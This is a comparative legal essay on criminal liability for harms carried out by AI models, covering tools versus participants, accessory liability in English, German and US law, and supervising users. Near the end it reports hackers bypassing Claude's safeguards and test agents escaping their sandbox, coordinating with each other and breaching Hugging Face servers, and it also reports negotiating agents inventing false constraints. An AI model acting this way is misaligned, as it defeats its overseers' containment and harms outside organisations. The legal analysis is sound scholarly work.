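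On that approach, a user who tells a model to phone a list of pensioners immediately has probably begun an attempt. If the model must first spend two days finding the pensioners, he probably has not begun one yet, even though he has nothing left to do. If the model were the offender and the police stopped it during those two days, the user would have made only a failed attempt to instigate a fraud, which German law does not ordinarily punish. Teichmann adds that an attacker who can still send a stop command may be able to withdraw from an attempt by preventing the harm. The same should apply to a user who stops the calls before anyone has paid.

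Cases of excess, where the harm goes beyond what the attacker intended, are harder. A flood of traffic may hit systems that he never chose, and a self-spreading program may spread faster than he planned. Teichmann first asks whether the harm came from the danger the attacker created or from an unusual course of events, and then how far the attacker's intent extended. It may matter that he could not stop the program once it was running. If he did not intend the additional harm, he may still be guilty of causing it negligently, where that is an offence. If the model were a participant, the user could say that the excess was the model's own crime, as he might say of a human accomplice who went too far, and that would leave no human to convict of it.

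The classification also affects whether helpers are liable, because there can be no accessory without a guilty offender. Some international lawyers have looked for a way round this in joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed. Its extended form makes those who share a criminal plan responsible for further crimes that were a natural and foreseeable consequence of it. Coco doubts that this covers an AI system that goes beyond the plan, because the doctrine still requires somebody to commit the further crime. The doctrine is also missing from the Rome Statute.

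In the ordered fraud, treating the model as a tool solves the problem, because the user is a guilty offender and a deployer who knowingly helped him can be an accessory. If the user is innocent too, the deployer has nobody to be an accessory to and can be guilty only for what he himself did and intended.

Teichmann warns that if a machine could be "another", prosecutors might call whoever supplied the infrastructure an indirect perpetrator of whatever other people did with it. He insists that renting out access to a botnet does not by itself make somebody a perpetrator of the attack that follows. Whether it does depends on the supplier's connection to the plan, control over the contribution and intent.

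### Operational agency

Calling the model a tool does not help a prosecutor prove intent if the user asked for something lawful and the model found an unlawful way to do it. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that courts examine how the model works and treat what they find as evidence about the people behind it. They call this method "operational agency", and it does not make the model a legal person.

It treats the goals that people built into the system as evidence of their intent, the system's ability to predict outcomes as evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards as evidence of how much care they took.

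Their running example concerns copyright infringement, not crime. A user asks a system called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches other agents, called ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user did not ask for this and may not know that the ScraperBots exist.

Mukherjee and Chang then imagine what a claimant might find in the developer's files. CreatorBot's reward function puts the speed of data collection ahead of legal compliance, which suggests recklessness. The developer's own tests showed that unlawful copying was the most efficient way to reach the goal, and the logs show that CreatorBot carried on after warnings of probable infringement, so the developer can hardly call the result unforeseeable. The only safeguard was a list of known pirate sites, although a better filter was feasible, and CreatorBot could launch other agents without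 the user's approval.

They draw this as a graph, with arrows between the people, companies and AI systems involved, and weight each arrow by how much it matters for liability. The developer's arrow is "heavy". A user who innocently asks for a report on renewable energy gets a "light" one. A user who tells CreatorBot to play an unrestricted archivist and get round the access controls on a competitor's research portal gets a heavy one, though the developer may still share liability for making the system so easy to misuse. The arrow from CreatorBot to the ScraperBots is used to trace the harm back to the people who shaped CreatorBot's behaviour, and assigns no fault to either system.

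The example is persuasive partly because Mukherjee and Chang supplied damning evidence. In a criminal trial, the three proxies would not be equally useful. A reward function that favours unlawful copying is good evidence of purpose if somebody chose it for that reason. A warning in a log is weaker evidence, because it does not prove that a person read it. Mukherjee and Chang would hold the developer to "constructive knowledge", meaning that the law treats it as knowing what its system had flagged. That may be enough for negligence, but most serious crimes require more. They would also count knowledge "embedded" in the training data, but a model trained on much of the internet has processed descriptions of almost every crime. The third proxy, weak safeguards, mainly proves carelessness.

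The method is more useful to a criminal court when the records show what a particular person knew. If the user in the recruited courier case asked only for a lawful way to raise money, it would matter a great deal whether he had opened the model's messages to the student.

### The phantom agent

Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never simply described someone's state of mind, because courts infer it from conduct and attribute it to companies, which have no minds. A court could therefore treat an AI system's behaviour as intentional for a particular legal purpose while holding only people and companies responsible for it. The title refers to a system that acts in practice but cannot be held legally responsible.

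Gervais and Nay separate three issues that they think others confuse: whether a system is a legal person, who is responsible for its conduct, and which rules should manage the risk. To decide who is responsible, they propose that a court consider five factors: how much initiative the system showed, whether it kept to its goal despite obstacles, whether its design invited people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting was.

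The paper supports the first two factors with experiments. In fifty trials, an AI agent had to build a server with a login system despite missing software, permission errors and other faults. It sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In a hundred simulated negotiations over a software licence, pairs of agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

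The negotiations are more relevant to fraud, since the agents made false statements in pursuit of a lawful goal. But bluffing about a budget is common among human negotiators and very different from impersonating a bank. The coding agent Claude Code also designed, ran and made a preliminary evaluation of the experiments with minimal human steering. The results give a deployer reason to expect some deception from a negotiating agent, though not necessarily criminal deception.

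For criminal law, Gervais and Nay reject attributing guilt to the system and focus on whether the decision to release it was reckless. As evidence about AI agents accumulates, deployers will find it harder to say that they were unaware of the risks, and a deployer who deliberately avoids testing may be wilfully blind to them. This approach suits criminal law better than constructive knowledge because it depends on what the deployer actually knew or chose not to find out.

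Gervais and Nay's factor about unexplained behaviour is less suitable. They suggest that courts might draw adverse inferences against a defendant who cannot explain his system. That could be fair in a civil case, but in a criminal trial it would risk shifting the burden of proof to the defence. They also want criminal law to remain a backstop, and consider civil liability and regulation often more appropriate.

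### Convicting the machine

In 2015 an art project called Random Darknet Shopper used a program with $100 in bitcoin a week to spend in an online marketplace. A Swiss gallery exhibited its purchases, which included Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The police seized the program and its purchases, and later returned everything except the Ecstasy. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, use the case to introduce a more difficult one, in which a program meant to buy necessities for student rooms learns to shop more widely and buys Ecstasy in a way that its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. They call this a "Hard AI Crime", in which a machine has in effect committed a crime and no identifiable person acted with criminal culpability.

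Hallevy would convict the machine if it met every element of the offence, including the mental element, as courts convict companies. Ying Hu, whom Abbott and Sarch also discuss, would convict only robots that can make morally relevant decisions, communicate them to humans and act without immediate supervision. Abbott and Sarch think that punishing AI could have some deterrent effect and would express condemnation of the harm.

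Abbott and Sarch answer the objection that a machine has no guilty mind by distinguishing legal culpability from moral blame. They consider attributing other people's mental states to the system, relying on offences that need no mental element, or developing a test for the system's own mental state. The comparison with companies helps least in the hard cases. Mukherjee and Chang point out that corporate criminal liability still requires a guilty person whose intent a court can attribute to the company, and a Hard AI Crime may have no such person. Offences that need no mental element avoid this problem, but fraud requires one.

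Another objection is that a machine lacks the capacity for guilt, which in Coco's view requires free will and awareness. The persistence that Gervais and Nay observed does not meet that standard, because an agent can keep trying to build a server without understanding right and wrong. A model that refuses unlawful requests comes closer because its behaviour responds to rules, but this does not show that it is aware.

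A model is also hard to punish. Abbott and Sarch mention censure, deactivation and reprogramming, but Coco doubts that these mean anything to a machine that cannot suffer or feel guilt. Gervais and Nay add that an AI agent can reappear in another form, which makes punishing it less effective. Switching off a dangerous system may well protect people, but a regulator could order that without a conviction. If the aim is to deter the owner, fining the owner would be simpler.

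Abbott and Sarch ultimately decide against punishing AI. They think it would require radical legal changes, could cause conceptual confusion and could lead to demands for AI rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, and possibly wider civil liability. The developers of the student-room shopper might then have to pay for harm it caused, but nobody would be guilty of buying the Ecstasy unless one of the new offences covered the developers.

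## Helping or encouraging someone else's crime

Boris drew up the list of elderly customers for Anna. He never spoke to any of them, and she could probably have found them without him, but he is still guilty of the fraud if he knew what the list was for and meant to help her. The shop assistant who sold Anna her telephone also helped her, but he is not guilty unless he knew much more about her plans than a shop assistant usually would. Very little help is enough to make someone an accessory, so most difficult cases depend on what the helper knew and intended.

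### How little help is enough

In *R v Giannetto*, the prosecution argued that a husband had either killed his wife himself or encouraged another man to kill her, but it could not say which. The Court of Appeal held that a jury could convict him of murder on that basis, according to LCCSA's *R v Giannetto* (1996), a solicitors' case note. To show how little encouragement is enough, the trial judge had told the jurors that if a man says he is going to kill a husband's wife, and the husband answers "oh goody", the husband is an accessory to the murder. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) cites the case for the rule that encouragement need not be substantial.

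American federal law requires just as little help. In *Rosemond v. United States*, Kagan (2014) relied on old treatises that treated the amount of help as immaterial, and held that a person who helps with one part of a crime helps with all of it. A footnote in FindLaw's copy of the judgment gives the example of a kidnapping in which one person lures the victim into a car, another drives, a third lends her house and a fourth distracts possible witnesses. None of them does everything that kidnapping requires, but all four are guilty if they have the necessary intent. The Model Penal Code also covers people who try to help and fail.

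Someone whose words encourage an offender is liable for the crime only if they meant to encourage it. In *Hicks v. United States* (1893), which appears in Open Casebook's *Accountability for the Acts of Others*, John Hicks was present when his companion shot a man dead. Witnesses had heard Hicks tell the victim to take off his hat and die like a man. The trial judge let the jury convict Hicks if his words had encouraged the killer. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the jury also had to find that Hicks had intended his words to encourage the killer.

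Being at the scene, or being a friend of the offender, does not prove encouragement either. But Hughes and Toulson point out that most people are bolder in a group, so a jury may find that someone helped simply by adding to the numbers in a confrontation.

### Whether the help has to make a difference

In *R v Calhaem* (1985), a woman hired a private detective to kill her rival in love. He testified that he went to the house meaning only to stage a failed attempt, but the victim screamed and he went berserk and killed her. On his account, the woman's instructions were no longer his reason for killing. The Court of Appeal upheld her murder conviction because a person can be guilty of counselling a crime without having caused it.

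Sharp (2022), in *R v Taalib Rowe & Ors*, confirmed the rule. Four men followed a stranger into a London park, apparently mistaking him for a member of a rival gang, and one of them shot him. One of the men convicted of murder argued that an accessory's encouragement must have had at least some effect on events. The court rejected this argument as unarguable. The encouragement must be capable of acting on the offender's mind, and the trial judge had told the jury that it must have come to the gunman's attention before he fired. The prosecution did not have to show that the encouragement had influenced the gunman.

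Hughes and Toulson justify the rule partly on the practical ground that when a crowd is cheering an attacker on, nobody can prove that any one voice made the difference. However, help can lose its effect before the crime takes place. In a case from 1672, three men rode out to commit highway robbery, and one of them turned off at Hounslow and did not come back. The other two robbed somebody three miles away that day. The man who left was not an accessory, because his encouragement had lost its effect by then.

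English law does require a causal link when someone is charged with "procuring" an offence. The Crown Prosecution Service cites a 1975 case, which held that a man who secretly laces a friend's drinks, knowing that the friend will drive home, procures the friend's drink-driving because the friend would not otherwise have committed the offence.

German courts likewise require only that the help furthered the crime in some way. But most German scholars say the help must have been a cause of the result, according to strafrecht-online's *Übersicht*, a revision sheet for law students.

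Some British politicians also want a stricter test for liability. The UK Parliament's *Joint Enterprise (Significant Contribution) Bill* (2024), sponsored by the Labour MP Kim Johnson, would have restricted liability to people who commit an offence directly or make a significant contribution to it. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records a similar proposal in the House of Lords that February. The Law Commission is reviewing homicide law, but Solicitor News' *Law Commission proposes biggest homicide law reform in generations* reports that the Commission does not propose to reform the general law of accessories.

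### What the helper has to know and want

Legal systems differ more over the mental element. Under the Model Penal Code, an accomplice must act with the purpose of promoting or facilitating the offence. If Boris knows that Anna will use his list for fraud but cares only about his fee, he is not her accomplice, although a jury might infer from an inflated fee that he wanted the fraud to succeed. An early draft of the Code would have covered people who knowingly gave substantial help, but the American Law Institute rejected that provision. Some states have since made such help a lesser offence, which New York calls criminal facilitation.

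Federal law is less clear. Justus Rosemond and two other people went to a park to sell a pound of marijuana. A buyer punched one of the sellers and ran off with the drugs, and either Rosemond or his companion Joseph fired at the buyers. Using or carrying a gun in a drug deal adds at least five years to a federal sentence. The prosecution argued that Rosemond was guilty of the gun offence even if Joseph had fired.

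Kagan held that Rosemond was guilty if he took an active part in the deal knowing in advance that one of the others would be armed. It did not matter whether he wanted the gun there, but he had to learn of it early enough to have a realistic chance of walking away. Someone who first notices a gun during a sale may go through with it because running off would be more dangerous, and a jury may then find that he intended only an unarmed deal. The trial judge had not told the jury when Rosemond had to have known about the gun, so the Supreme Court sent the case back.

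Justice Alito, in a partial dissent reproduced by FindLaw, objected that the majority first avoided deciding whether an accomplice needs purpose or only knowledge. It then required purpose in the case of a man who notices the gun too late, without explaining why. Alito also thought the majority had confused intent with motive. His example was Jean Valjean, who stole a loaf to feed a starving family but still intended to steal it. Alito is right that a man who completes an armed deal to avoid a shooting intends to complete it. The majority's result is easier to defend on the ground that people should answer only for the crime they chose to join.

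To be guilty of helping or encouraging a crime under English law, a person must intend to help or encourage it and know of any existing facts that make it a crime. But for about thirty years before 2016, a harsher rule applied when two people set out to commit one crime and one of them went on to commit another. If one of two burglars killed the householder, the other was guilty of murder as long as he had foreseen that this might happen and carried on.

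The Supreme Court abolished that rule in *R v Jogee*. In June 2011, Jogee stood outside a house in Leicester, hitting a car with a bottle and shouting encouragement to his friend Hirsi, who was inside with a kitchen knife. Hirsi stabbed a man to death. The trial judge told the jury to convict Jogee of murder if he had encouraged Hirsi and realised that Hirsi might use the knife to cause really serious harm. The Supreme Court held that this was wrong, because foresight is evidence of intention and not a substitute for it. The old rule had also made it easier to convict a helper of murder than to convict the killer. At a retrial, a jury acquitted Jogee of murder and convicted him of manslaughter.

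Some papers on AI and criminal liability still cite the abolished rule as current law. Older English judgments may also be out of date. In *Regina v Bryce*, Astill, Potter and Hooper (2004) treated it as enough that a person who deliberately helped beforehand had foreseen the offence as a "real possibility", which is hard to reconcile with *Jogee*. In the United States, some courts still hold accomplices responsible for further crimes that were a natural and probable consequence of the one they helped with. Hallevy's second model of AI liability is based on the same idea. The US Supreme Court expressed no view on that rule in *Rosemond*.

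An accessory in English law can intend to help with a crime without wanting it to happen. Bank robbers may hope never to fire their guns but still intend to fire them if the guards resist. Hughes and Toulson also give the example of someone who supplies a weapon to a man with no lawful use for it. If the supplier intends to give the man the means to commit a crime, he is an accessory to that crime even if he does not care whether it happens.

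A helper does not need to know exactly which crime will be committed. In a Northern Irish case, a member of a paramilitary group guided a car to a country inn, knowing that the men in the car planned a violent attack but not whether they would shoot, bomb or burn. That was enough to make him an accessory to the bombing. By contrast, two solicitors who handled the sale of a house at an illegally high price were not accessories, because they did not know that the buyer had already paid the builder an extra £250.

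German law requires less. The helper must intend both the offender's crime and his own contribution, but conditional intent is enough. He has conditional intent if he recognises that the other person may be about to commit a crime and accepts that possibility. He need not know the time, place or victim. An expert who writes a false valuation for a client can be an accessory to fraud if he realises that the client will use it to deceive lenders, even if he does not know which ones.

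Suppose Boris thought Anna was probably a fraudster, but drew up the list anyway because he needed the money. A German court could convict him if he had accepted that she might use it for fraud. An English jury could convict him only if it was sure he intended to help her commit fraud, and his suspicion would be evidence of that intent. Under the Model Penal Code, he would not be guilty unless he wanted her to succeed.

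### Refusing to find out

Boris might also cut Anna off when she starts to explain what the list is for. Lawyers call this wilful blindness, and it can count as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court drew on criminal law to set two conditions. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable, and he must deliberately avoid learning of it. Someone who carries a stranger's suitcase through customs is wilfully blind if he thinks it very likely contains drugs and leaves it locked to avoid finding out, but merely careless if he never considers what is inside.

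English courts also treat people who deliberately avoid learning an obvious fact as knowing it. German courts can usually reach the same result through conditional intent, since someone who avoids confirming a suspicion has already recognised that it may be true.

But wilful blindness can only substitute for knowledge. If the law requires purpose, as the Model Penal Code does, the prosecution must still prove that Boris wanted the fraud to succeed. His refusal to listen may show only that he did not care whether it did.

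### Selling a screwdriver

German lawyers use the term "neutral assistance" for ordinary goods, services or information that also help a criminal, such as the telephone the shop assistant sold Anna. The BGH (2016) did not treat any everyday or professional act as automatically neutral, because almost any act can take place in a criminal context. Its current test, which the BGH (2025) restated in July, depends on what the offender is doing and how much the helper knows about it.

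If a man tells a shopkeeper that he wants a screwdriver only to burgle a flat, and the shopkeeper sells it to him, the shopkeeper is an accessory when the man uses it in the burglary. Because the shopkeeper knows that the customer's sole aim is a crime, the sale is no longer an everyday transaction, and the court regards the shopkeeper as having sided with the burglar.

If the man merely seems nervous and the shopkeeper thinks he might be a burglar, the shopkeeper is normally not guilty, unless the risk the shopkeeper recognised was so high that he made it his business to support someone evidently inclined to offend. That might apply if the man had asked which screwdriver would force a window without waking anyone, but had not said whose window it was.

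A helper who knows for certain about the crime may still not be an accessory if the help makes sense apart from it. A shopkeeper who sells a joiner a screwdriver for his work does not become an accessory to tax evasion by knowing that the joiner never declares his income.

The July ruling concerned the manager of a construction company who gave work to subcontractors, knowing that the man behind them did not pay all of his workers' social insurance contributions. The regional court in Münster had treated the contracts as criminal assistance, along with renting out accommodation for the workers and recommending a tax adviser. The BGH disagreed, because the subcontractor was doing real building work and would have needed these things anyway. But the manager had also helped him move the work from one front company to the next to avoid detection, and had kept misleading records of hours worked.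 The BGH upheld three of the four convictions because of that conduct, though it set aside the sentences. It overturned the fourth conviction because the regional court had not identified any specific act of help.

Some German scholars reject special treatment for neutral assistance. A teaching case from strafrecht-online (2019), about somebody who sells a pair of scissors, sets out their argument that help is just as blameworthy when it looks ordinary, and that the law on accessories applies to every profession. They could add that the BGH's test gives a shopkeeper a reason not to ask questions, because he is at less legal risk if he only suspects a crime than if he knows about it. The exception for very high risks only partly solves this problem. The rule is still worth having, because conditional intent is a low threshold, and without the rule anybody who served a suspicious customer could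 be prosecuted.

English law has no separate rule for neutral assistance. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), Devlin wrote that a man who deliberately sells a gun to be used for murder can be an accessory even if his only interest is the profit. The same reasoning would apply to a shopkeeper who knows about the planned burglary. If he merely suspects it, a jury would have to decide whether he intended to help. The Serious Crime Act 2007 addresses the shopkeeper's position more explicitly. A person who helps believing that an offence will take place can be guilty even if it never does, but he has a defence if he acted reasonably in the circumstances as he believed them to be.

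Under the Model Penal Code, the shopkeeper is guilty only if he wants the burglary to succeed. In *Rosemond*, the Supreme Court left open what would make a gun-shop owner an accomplice when he knows but does not care how a buyer will use a gun. Just Security concludes from cases against companies that knowing and not caring is generally not enough.

### Instigation and strengthening a decision

Clara is an instigator under German law because she talked Anna into the fraud. If Anna had already made up her mind, Clara could at most be an accessory, for instance if she strengthened Anna's resolve by calming her doubts the night before. Most German lawyers accept that this "psychological" help counts as assistance, though a minority does not. A German court must reduce Clara's sentence if she is an accessory, but not if she is an instigator.

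A person can still instigate someone who is thinking about a crime but has not decided to commit it. Persuading an offender to commit a worse version of a crime he has already decided on is harder to classify. In 1964, the BGH held that a man who persuaded robbers to take a club with them had instigated the whole aggravated robbery. Critics reply that the robbers were going to commit robbery anyway, so he should be liable only for what he added.

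The distinction matters less in English law, where saying "oh goody" to a would-be killer makes a man an accessory to murder whether or not the killer needed encouragement. But a court may still consider who had the idea when it passes sentence. It can also be hard to prove when someone decided to commit a crime, particularly if the only evidence comes from an offender who wants to blame someone else.

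### Why helpers are guilty at all

It is not obvious why an accessory should be guilty of a crime if he need not make a difference to it. Sanford Kadish's *Complicity, Cause and Blame* (1985) explains the accessory's guilt through the offender's free choice. A man who starts a fire causes the damage, because fire spreads without any further choice. But a man who encourages an arsonist does not cause the fire in the same sense, because the arsonist chooses to light it. The law therefore needs a separate doctrine to hold the accessory responsible, and that doctrine derives his guilt from the arsonist's.

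Kadish's theory also explains innocent agency. A nurse who unknowingly injects poison has not chosen to kill, so the doctor who deceived her caused the death and is a principal offender.

Kadish required that the help could have made a difference to the crime, but not that it was necessary. For example, in an 1894 Alabama case, Judge Tally knew that his brothers-in-law were pursuing a man to kill him and that somebody had telegraphed the man a warning. Tally telegraphed the operator and told him not to deliver it. The brothers killed the man, who might have died even if he had received the warning. The court held that Tally had aided the killing because he had deprived the victim of a chance to survive.

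In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), John Gardner replied that a free choice can also have causes. If Clara gives Anna a good reason to commit fraud and Anna acts on it, Anna has chosen freely and Clara has influenced her choice. According to Gardner, principals and accessories both make a causal difference, but an accessory does so through the principal's actions. An accessory can contribute to a crime that would have happened without him.

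This seems right about Clara and most useful help, but it fits less well with *Rowe*, where the court did not require the encouragement to have had any effect. If the gunman ignored the encouragement, it is hard to say what difference it made.

Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that a person can be accountable for what a group does without making a difference to the outcome. His example was the firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which thousands of airmen took part. Hardly any of them could have changed the outcome by staying at home, but Kutz thought each was accountable for what they did together because each had intentionally played a part in it. His theory explains the man who joins in a gang attack better than Gardner's does, but it does not explain the weapon supplier, who has no interest in whether the crime happens and can hardly be said to share in the plan.

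English law seems to combine these ideas. In an earlier judgment that Sharp quotes, Toulson saw good reason to treat help or encouragement as a material contribution once the offender had done what it was meant to support, even if he would have done it anyway. This approach means courts don't have to decide what the offender would otherwise have done, which nobody can know. It also makes the law depend heavily on intent, since a remark that had no effect can lead to a murder conviction.

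### Six kinds of help

The table compares English and German law for cases where the offender goes on to commit the crime. In England, wilful blindness counts as knowledge. Under the Model Penal Code, suspicion or knowledge is not enough in any of these cases unless the helper also wants the crime to succeed.

| Kind of help | The helper thinks a crime is possible | The helper knows that a crime is planned |
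|---|---|---|
| Saying "oh goody" to the offender | England: guilty if he intends to encourage the crime. Germany: guilty if he accepts that his words may strengthen the offender's resolve, and they do. | England: guilty if he intends to encourage the crime. Germany: guilty if he knowingly strengthens the offender's resolve. |
| Explaining how an ordinary lock works | England: normally not guilty. Germany: guilty only if the risk he recognises is very high. | England: guilty if he intends to help. Germany: guilty if the other person's only aim is the crime. |
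| Selling a screwdriver | England: normally not guilty. Germany: guilty only if the risk he recognises is very high. | England: guilty if he intends to help. Germany: guilty if the buyer's only aim is the crime. |
| Giving real building work to a firm that evades social insurance | England: normally not guilty. Germany: normally not guilty. | England: guilty only if he intends to help with the evasion. Germany: not guilty on the strength of the contract alone. |
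| Keeping false records that hide the crime while it continues | England: guilty if the jury infers an intention to help. Germany: guilty if he accepts the possibility. | Guilty in both countries if he intends the records to help. |
| Driving the offender to the scene and keeping watch | England: guilty if the jury infers an intention to help. Germany: guilty if he accepts the possibility. | Guilty in both countries. |

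## When a user has a model carry out the harmful act

A user who gets a model to ring the pensioners is the principal offender if he is guilty of the fraud at all, because nobody else is committing it with his help. His guilt depends on how much of the crime he had in mind when he gave the instruction, and a user can leave much of it for the model to work out.

### Four levels of instruction

Suppose a user needs £50,000, and a model rings pensioners, poses as their bank and gets them to transfer their savings to him. He may have told the model exactly whom to deceive and how. He may have told it to get hold of some pensioners' savings and left the method open. He may have asked it to raise the money for his business, having seen it lie to customers a month earlier. Or he may have made the same request of a model that had never given him any trouble. The table shows how English law would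 probably treat him in each case.

| The user's instruction | Principal offender | What the prosecution must prove about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and means both ordered: "Pose as their bank and get them to pay me" | The user | He was dishonest, knew the story was false and meant to gain by it |
| Criminal goal, means left open: "Get me their savings" | The user | He was dishonest and meant the model to lie if lying would work |
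| Lawful goal, fraud a known risk: "Raise £50,000" | The user, but only if he was willing to profit from lies | He was dishonest and meant to gain by any lies the model told; seeing the risk is not enough |
| Lawful goal, fraud unforeseen: "Raise £50,000" | Nobody | He had no guilty state of mind to prove |

If the user dictated the lie, there is little to argue about, and his own words are on record. Krook, who calls this scenario the "criminal user", adds that a court can order chat logs to be preserved, so deleting the conversation may not protect him. Krook is right that the user is guilty, but wrong to classify him as an accessory before the fact or a conspirator. An accessory helps with someone else's crime, and a conspiracy requires at least two people who agree, so neither charge fits a user acting alone with a model. These charges become possible only if another person knowingly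 joins in, such as someone the model has hired.

The case is only slightly harder when the user gives an open order. A user who tells a model to get other people's savings by any method that works did not choose the lie, but he should expect the method to be dishonest. If the model had broken into the accounts instead of ringing their owners, he would face charges of computer misuse as well. English courts already convict accessories who were this vague about the crime, as the Northern Irish bombing case shows, and there is no reason to require more precision from the person who gave the order.

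Where the user only knew of a risk, his liability depends on the offence. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a statement is false if it is untrue or misleading and the person making it knows that it is, or might be. A user who has seen the model make false statements arguably knows that its next ones might be untrue. But to be guilty, he must also be dishonest and intend to gain by the false statement. He probably had that intention if he thought that a few false statements would speed things up, but probably not if he hoped that the model would make none this time. A German court could convict him more easily, because conditional intent to deceive would normally be enough.

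Other offences, such as criminal damage in English law, require only recklessness, which means seeing a risk and unreasonably taking it. Suppose a farmer lets a model run his irrigation pumps, knowing that it has already flooded his neighbour's barn twice. If it floods the barn again, he may be guilty of criminal damage even if he did not want the flood.

In Krook's "misaligned agent" scenario, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and returns weeks later to find that it has set up a pyramid scheme, with a company, weekly meetings and a small cult to keep members committed. Neither the user nor the developer foresaw the crime, the user intended nothing unlawful, and the agent cannot have a mental element. There is no offender unless one of the people the agent hired knew about the scheme.

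Krook considers this unjust to the victims and warns that it leaves nobody to deter. He examines four parties in each of five scenarios and finds clear liability in only one of the twenty outcomes. That count overstates the gap, because five of the outcomes concern the agent itself, which he treats as incapable of guilt throughout, and another concerns a user whom the police cannot identify, which is a problem of detection. Criminal law also leaves many other harms without an offender, such as a death caused by brakes that failed without warning. But a pyramid scheme looks much more like a crime than a brake failure does, and its victims may find it hard to accept that there is no offender.

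A user who received the money innocently will usually have to give it back once he learns where it came from. If he dishonestly decides to keep it, he may be guilty of theft in English law, even though nobody was guilty of the fraud that brought it in.

### When the model does more than the user asked

When a human accomplice commits a crime beyond the agreed plan, the others may also be liable for it. Krook applies this principle to models. He says that a user who orders one crime is liable for a larger one of the same kind if the user foresaw it as a "possible" outcome. He relies on *Chan Wing-siu*, a 1985 Privy Council decision, but the Supreme Court abolished the rule from that case in *R v Jogee*.

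The rule would have been the wrong rule for a lone user anyway, because it governed when one person is liable for another's crime. If the model is a tool, there is no other person, so the user can only argue that he lacked the state of mind the offence requires, or that the harm came about in such an unusual way that he did not cause it.

When a model does more than the user asked, the excess often makes no difference to the user's guilt. If he tells the model to take £500 from each pensioner and it takes £5,000, he has still committed fraud, because the offence does not depend on the amount. He can argue about the difference at sentencing.

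The model may also deceive the wrong person. In *R v Latimer* (1886), a man swung his belt at someone he was quarrelling with in a pub and badly injured a woman standing nearby. He was guilty of wounding her because he had meant to injure somebody. By the same reasoning, a user who tells a model to defraud a Mrs Allen is guilty if it phones and deceives a different woman of that name. A German court might compare this to a shot that misses its target. The user would then be guilty of attempting to defraud the intended Mrs Allen but of no offence against the other, because German law has no offence of negligent fraud. If he had told the model to choose the victims itself, its choice would give him no defence in England or Germany.

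If the model does a different kind of harm from the one the user ordered, that harm is harder to attribute to him. In *R v Pembliton* (1874), a man threw a stone at some people he had been fighting and broke a window behind them. The court quashed his conviction for damaging the window because the jury had found that he meant to hit the people and had not found him reckless about the glass. Suppose a user orders a model only to deceive a pensioner, but she grows suspicious and the model threatens to publish her medical records unless she pays. The threat is blackmail, and the user has not committed it unless he meant the model to use threats if it had to. An instruction to do "whatever it takes" could be evidence that he did.

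Manslaughter is an exception, because someone who commits a crime that any sensible person would recognise as dangerous can be guilty of it if the crime kills, even if he never imagined a death. A user who had a model shut down a hospital's computers for ransom could be guilty of manslaughter if a patient died as a result.

### What supervision changes

Supervision matters mainly because of what the user learns from it. If the model prompts him for approval to tell customers that it is calling from their bank, and he clicks "yes", he has ordered the lie, even if his original request was innocent.

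A user who sees a fraud under way and lets it continue is also in a weak position. Krook mentions *Du Cros v Lambourne* (1907), in which a car owner who sat beside a dangerously fast driver could be guilty because he had the power to intervene. Krook rightly objects to applying the case to developers, who are not in the passenger seat. A user watching the model's messages appear on his screen is much closer to the car owner's position. But the car owner could be an accessory because the driver was committing an offence, and a model does not commit offences.

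*R v Miller* (1983) may therefore be the better comparison. A man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. He was guilty of arson because, having accidentally created the danger, he knowingly did nothing about it. A user who sees what his model is doing and leaves it running behaves in much the same way. It is less certain whether this reasoning extends from burning a house to telling a lie.

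A user who never looks at the agent's log may learn nothing, which makes it harder to convict him of any crime that requires intention or recklessness and gives him a reason not to look. Wilful blindness covers a user who suspects fraud and avoids the log for that reason, but not one who leaves the agent running and suspects nothing. As Krook explains, a duty to check every step would not work well. An agent may take hundreds of steps, reviewing them all would defeat the purpose of using it, and people who supervise automated systems tend to start trusting them.

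Krook would go further and make users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. One law he draws on is the Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous animal pay for the harm it does, however careful the keeper was. The comparison works well for compensation, which is the Act's subject, but it is less convincing as a reason to convict someone who asked a popular product for ordinary help. Krook also considers an offence of jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) but admits that it could apply to researchers.

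### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign in which hackers used Claude to automate much of the work. Qasim (2025), in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*, lists government agencies, large technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers among the targets. Krook puts the number of targets at thirty. The hackers bypassed Claude's safeguards and broke into a few of the organisations.

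Although Claude worked largely on its own, the case is legally simple. The hackers wanted access to systems they had no right to enter, and they used Claude to get it. They are the principal offenders even if they did not know how Claude would deal with each obstacle, just as they would be if they had typed every command themselves. If they were working for a government, their superiors may be guilty too, but that depends on the relationship between the people involved. The difficult part is finding the hackers and bringing them to court.

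### When the laboratory gives the instructions

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of hacking ability. No customer had asked for this. Each company had trained the model, run it and set it the task, so the developer was also the one giving instructions.

OpenAI's tests used a benchmark called ExploitGym, whose 898 tasks ask a model to exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of them. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access, but they found ways to communicate and reach the internet. They then looked for answers, and from 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded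 four private code repositories, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports from OpenAI's technical account.

One agent reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and might be outside the intended scope. Another stopped because it thought it should not do unauthorised harm, then carried on after a third agent posted the word "GO". Others refused to take part. Prosecutors could have built much of their case on such statements from a human hacker, but under current law a model's reasoning does not count as anyone's mental element.

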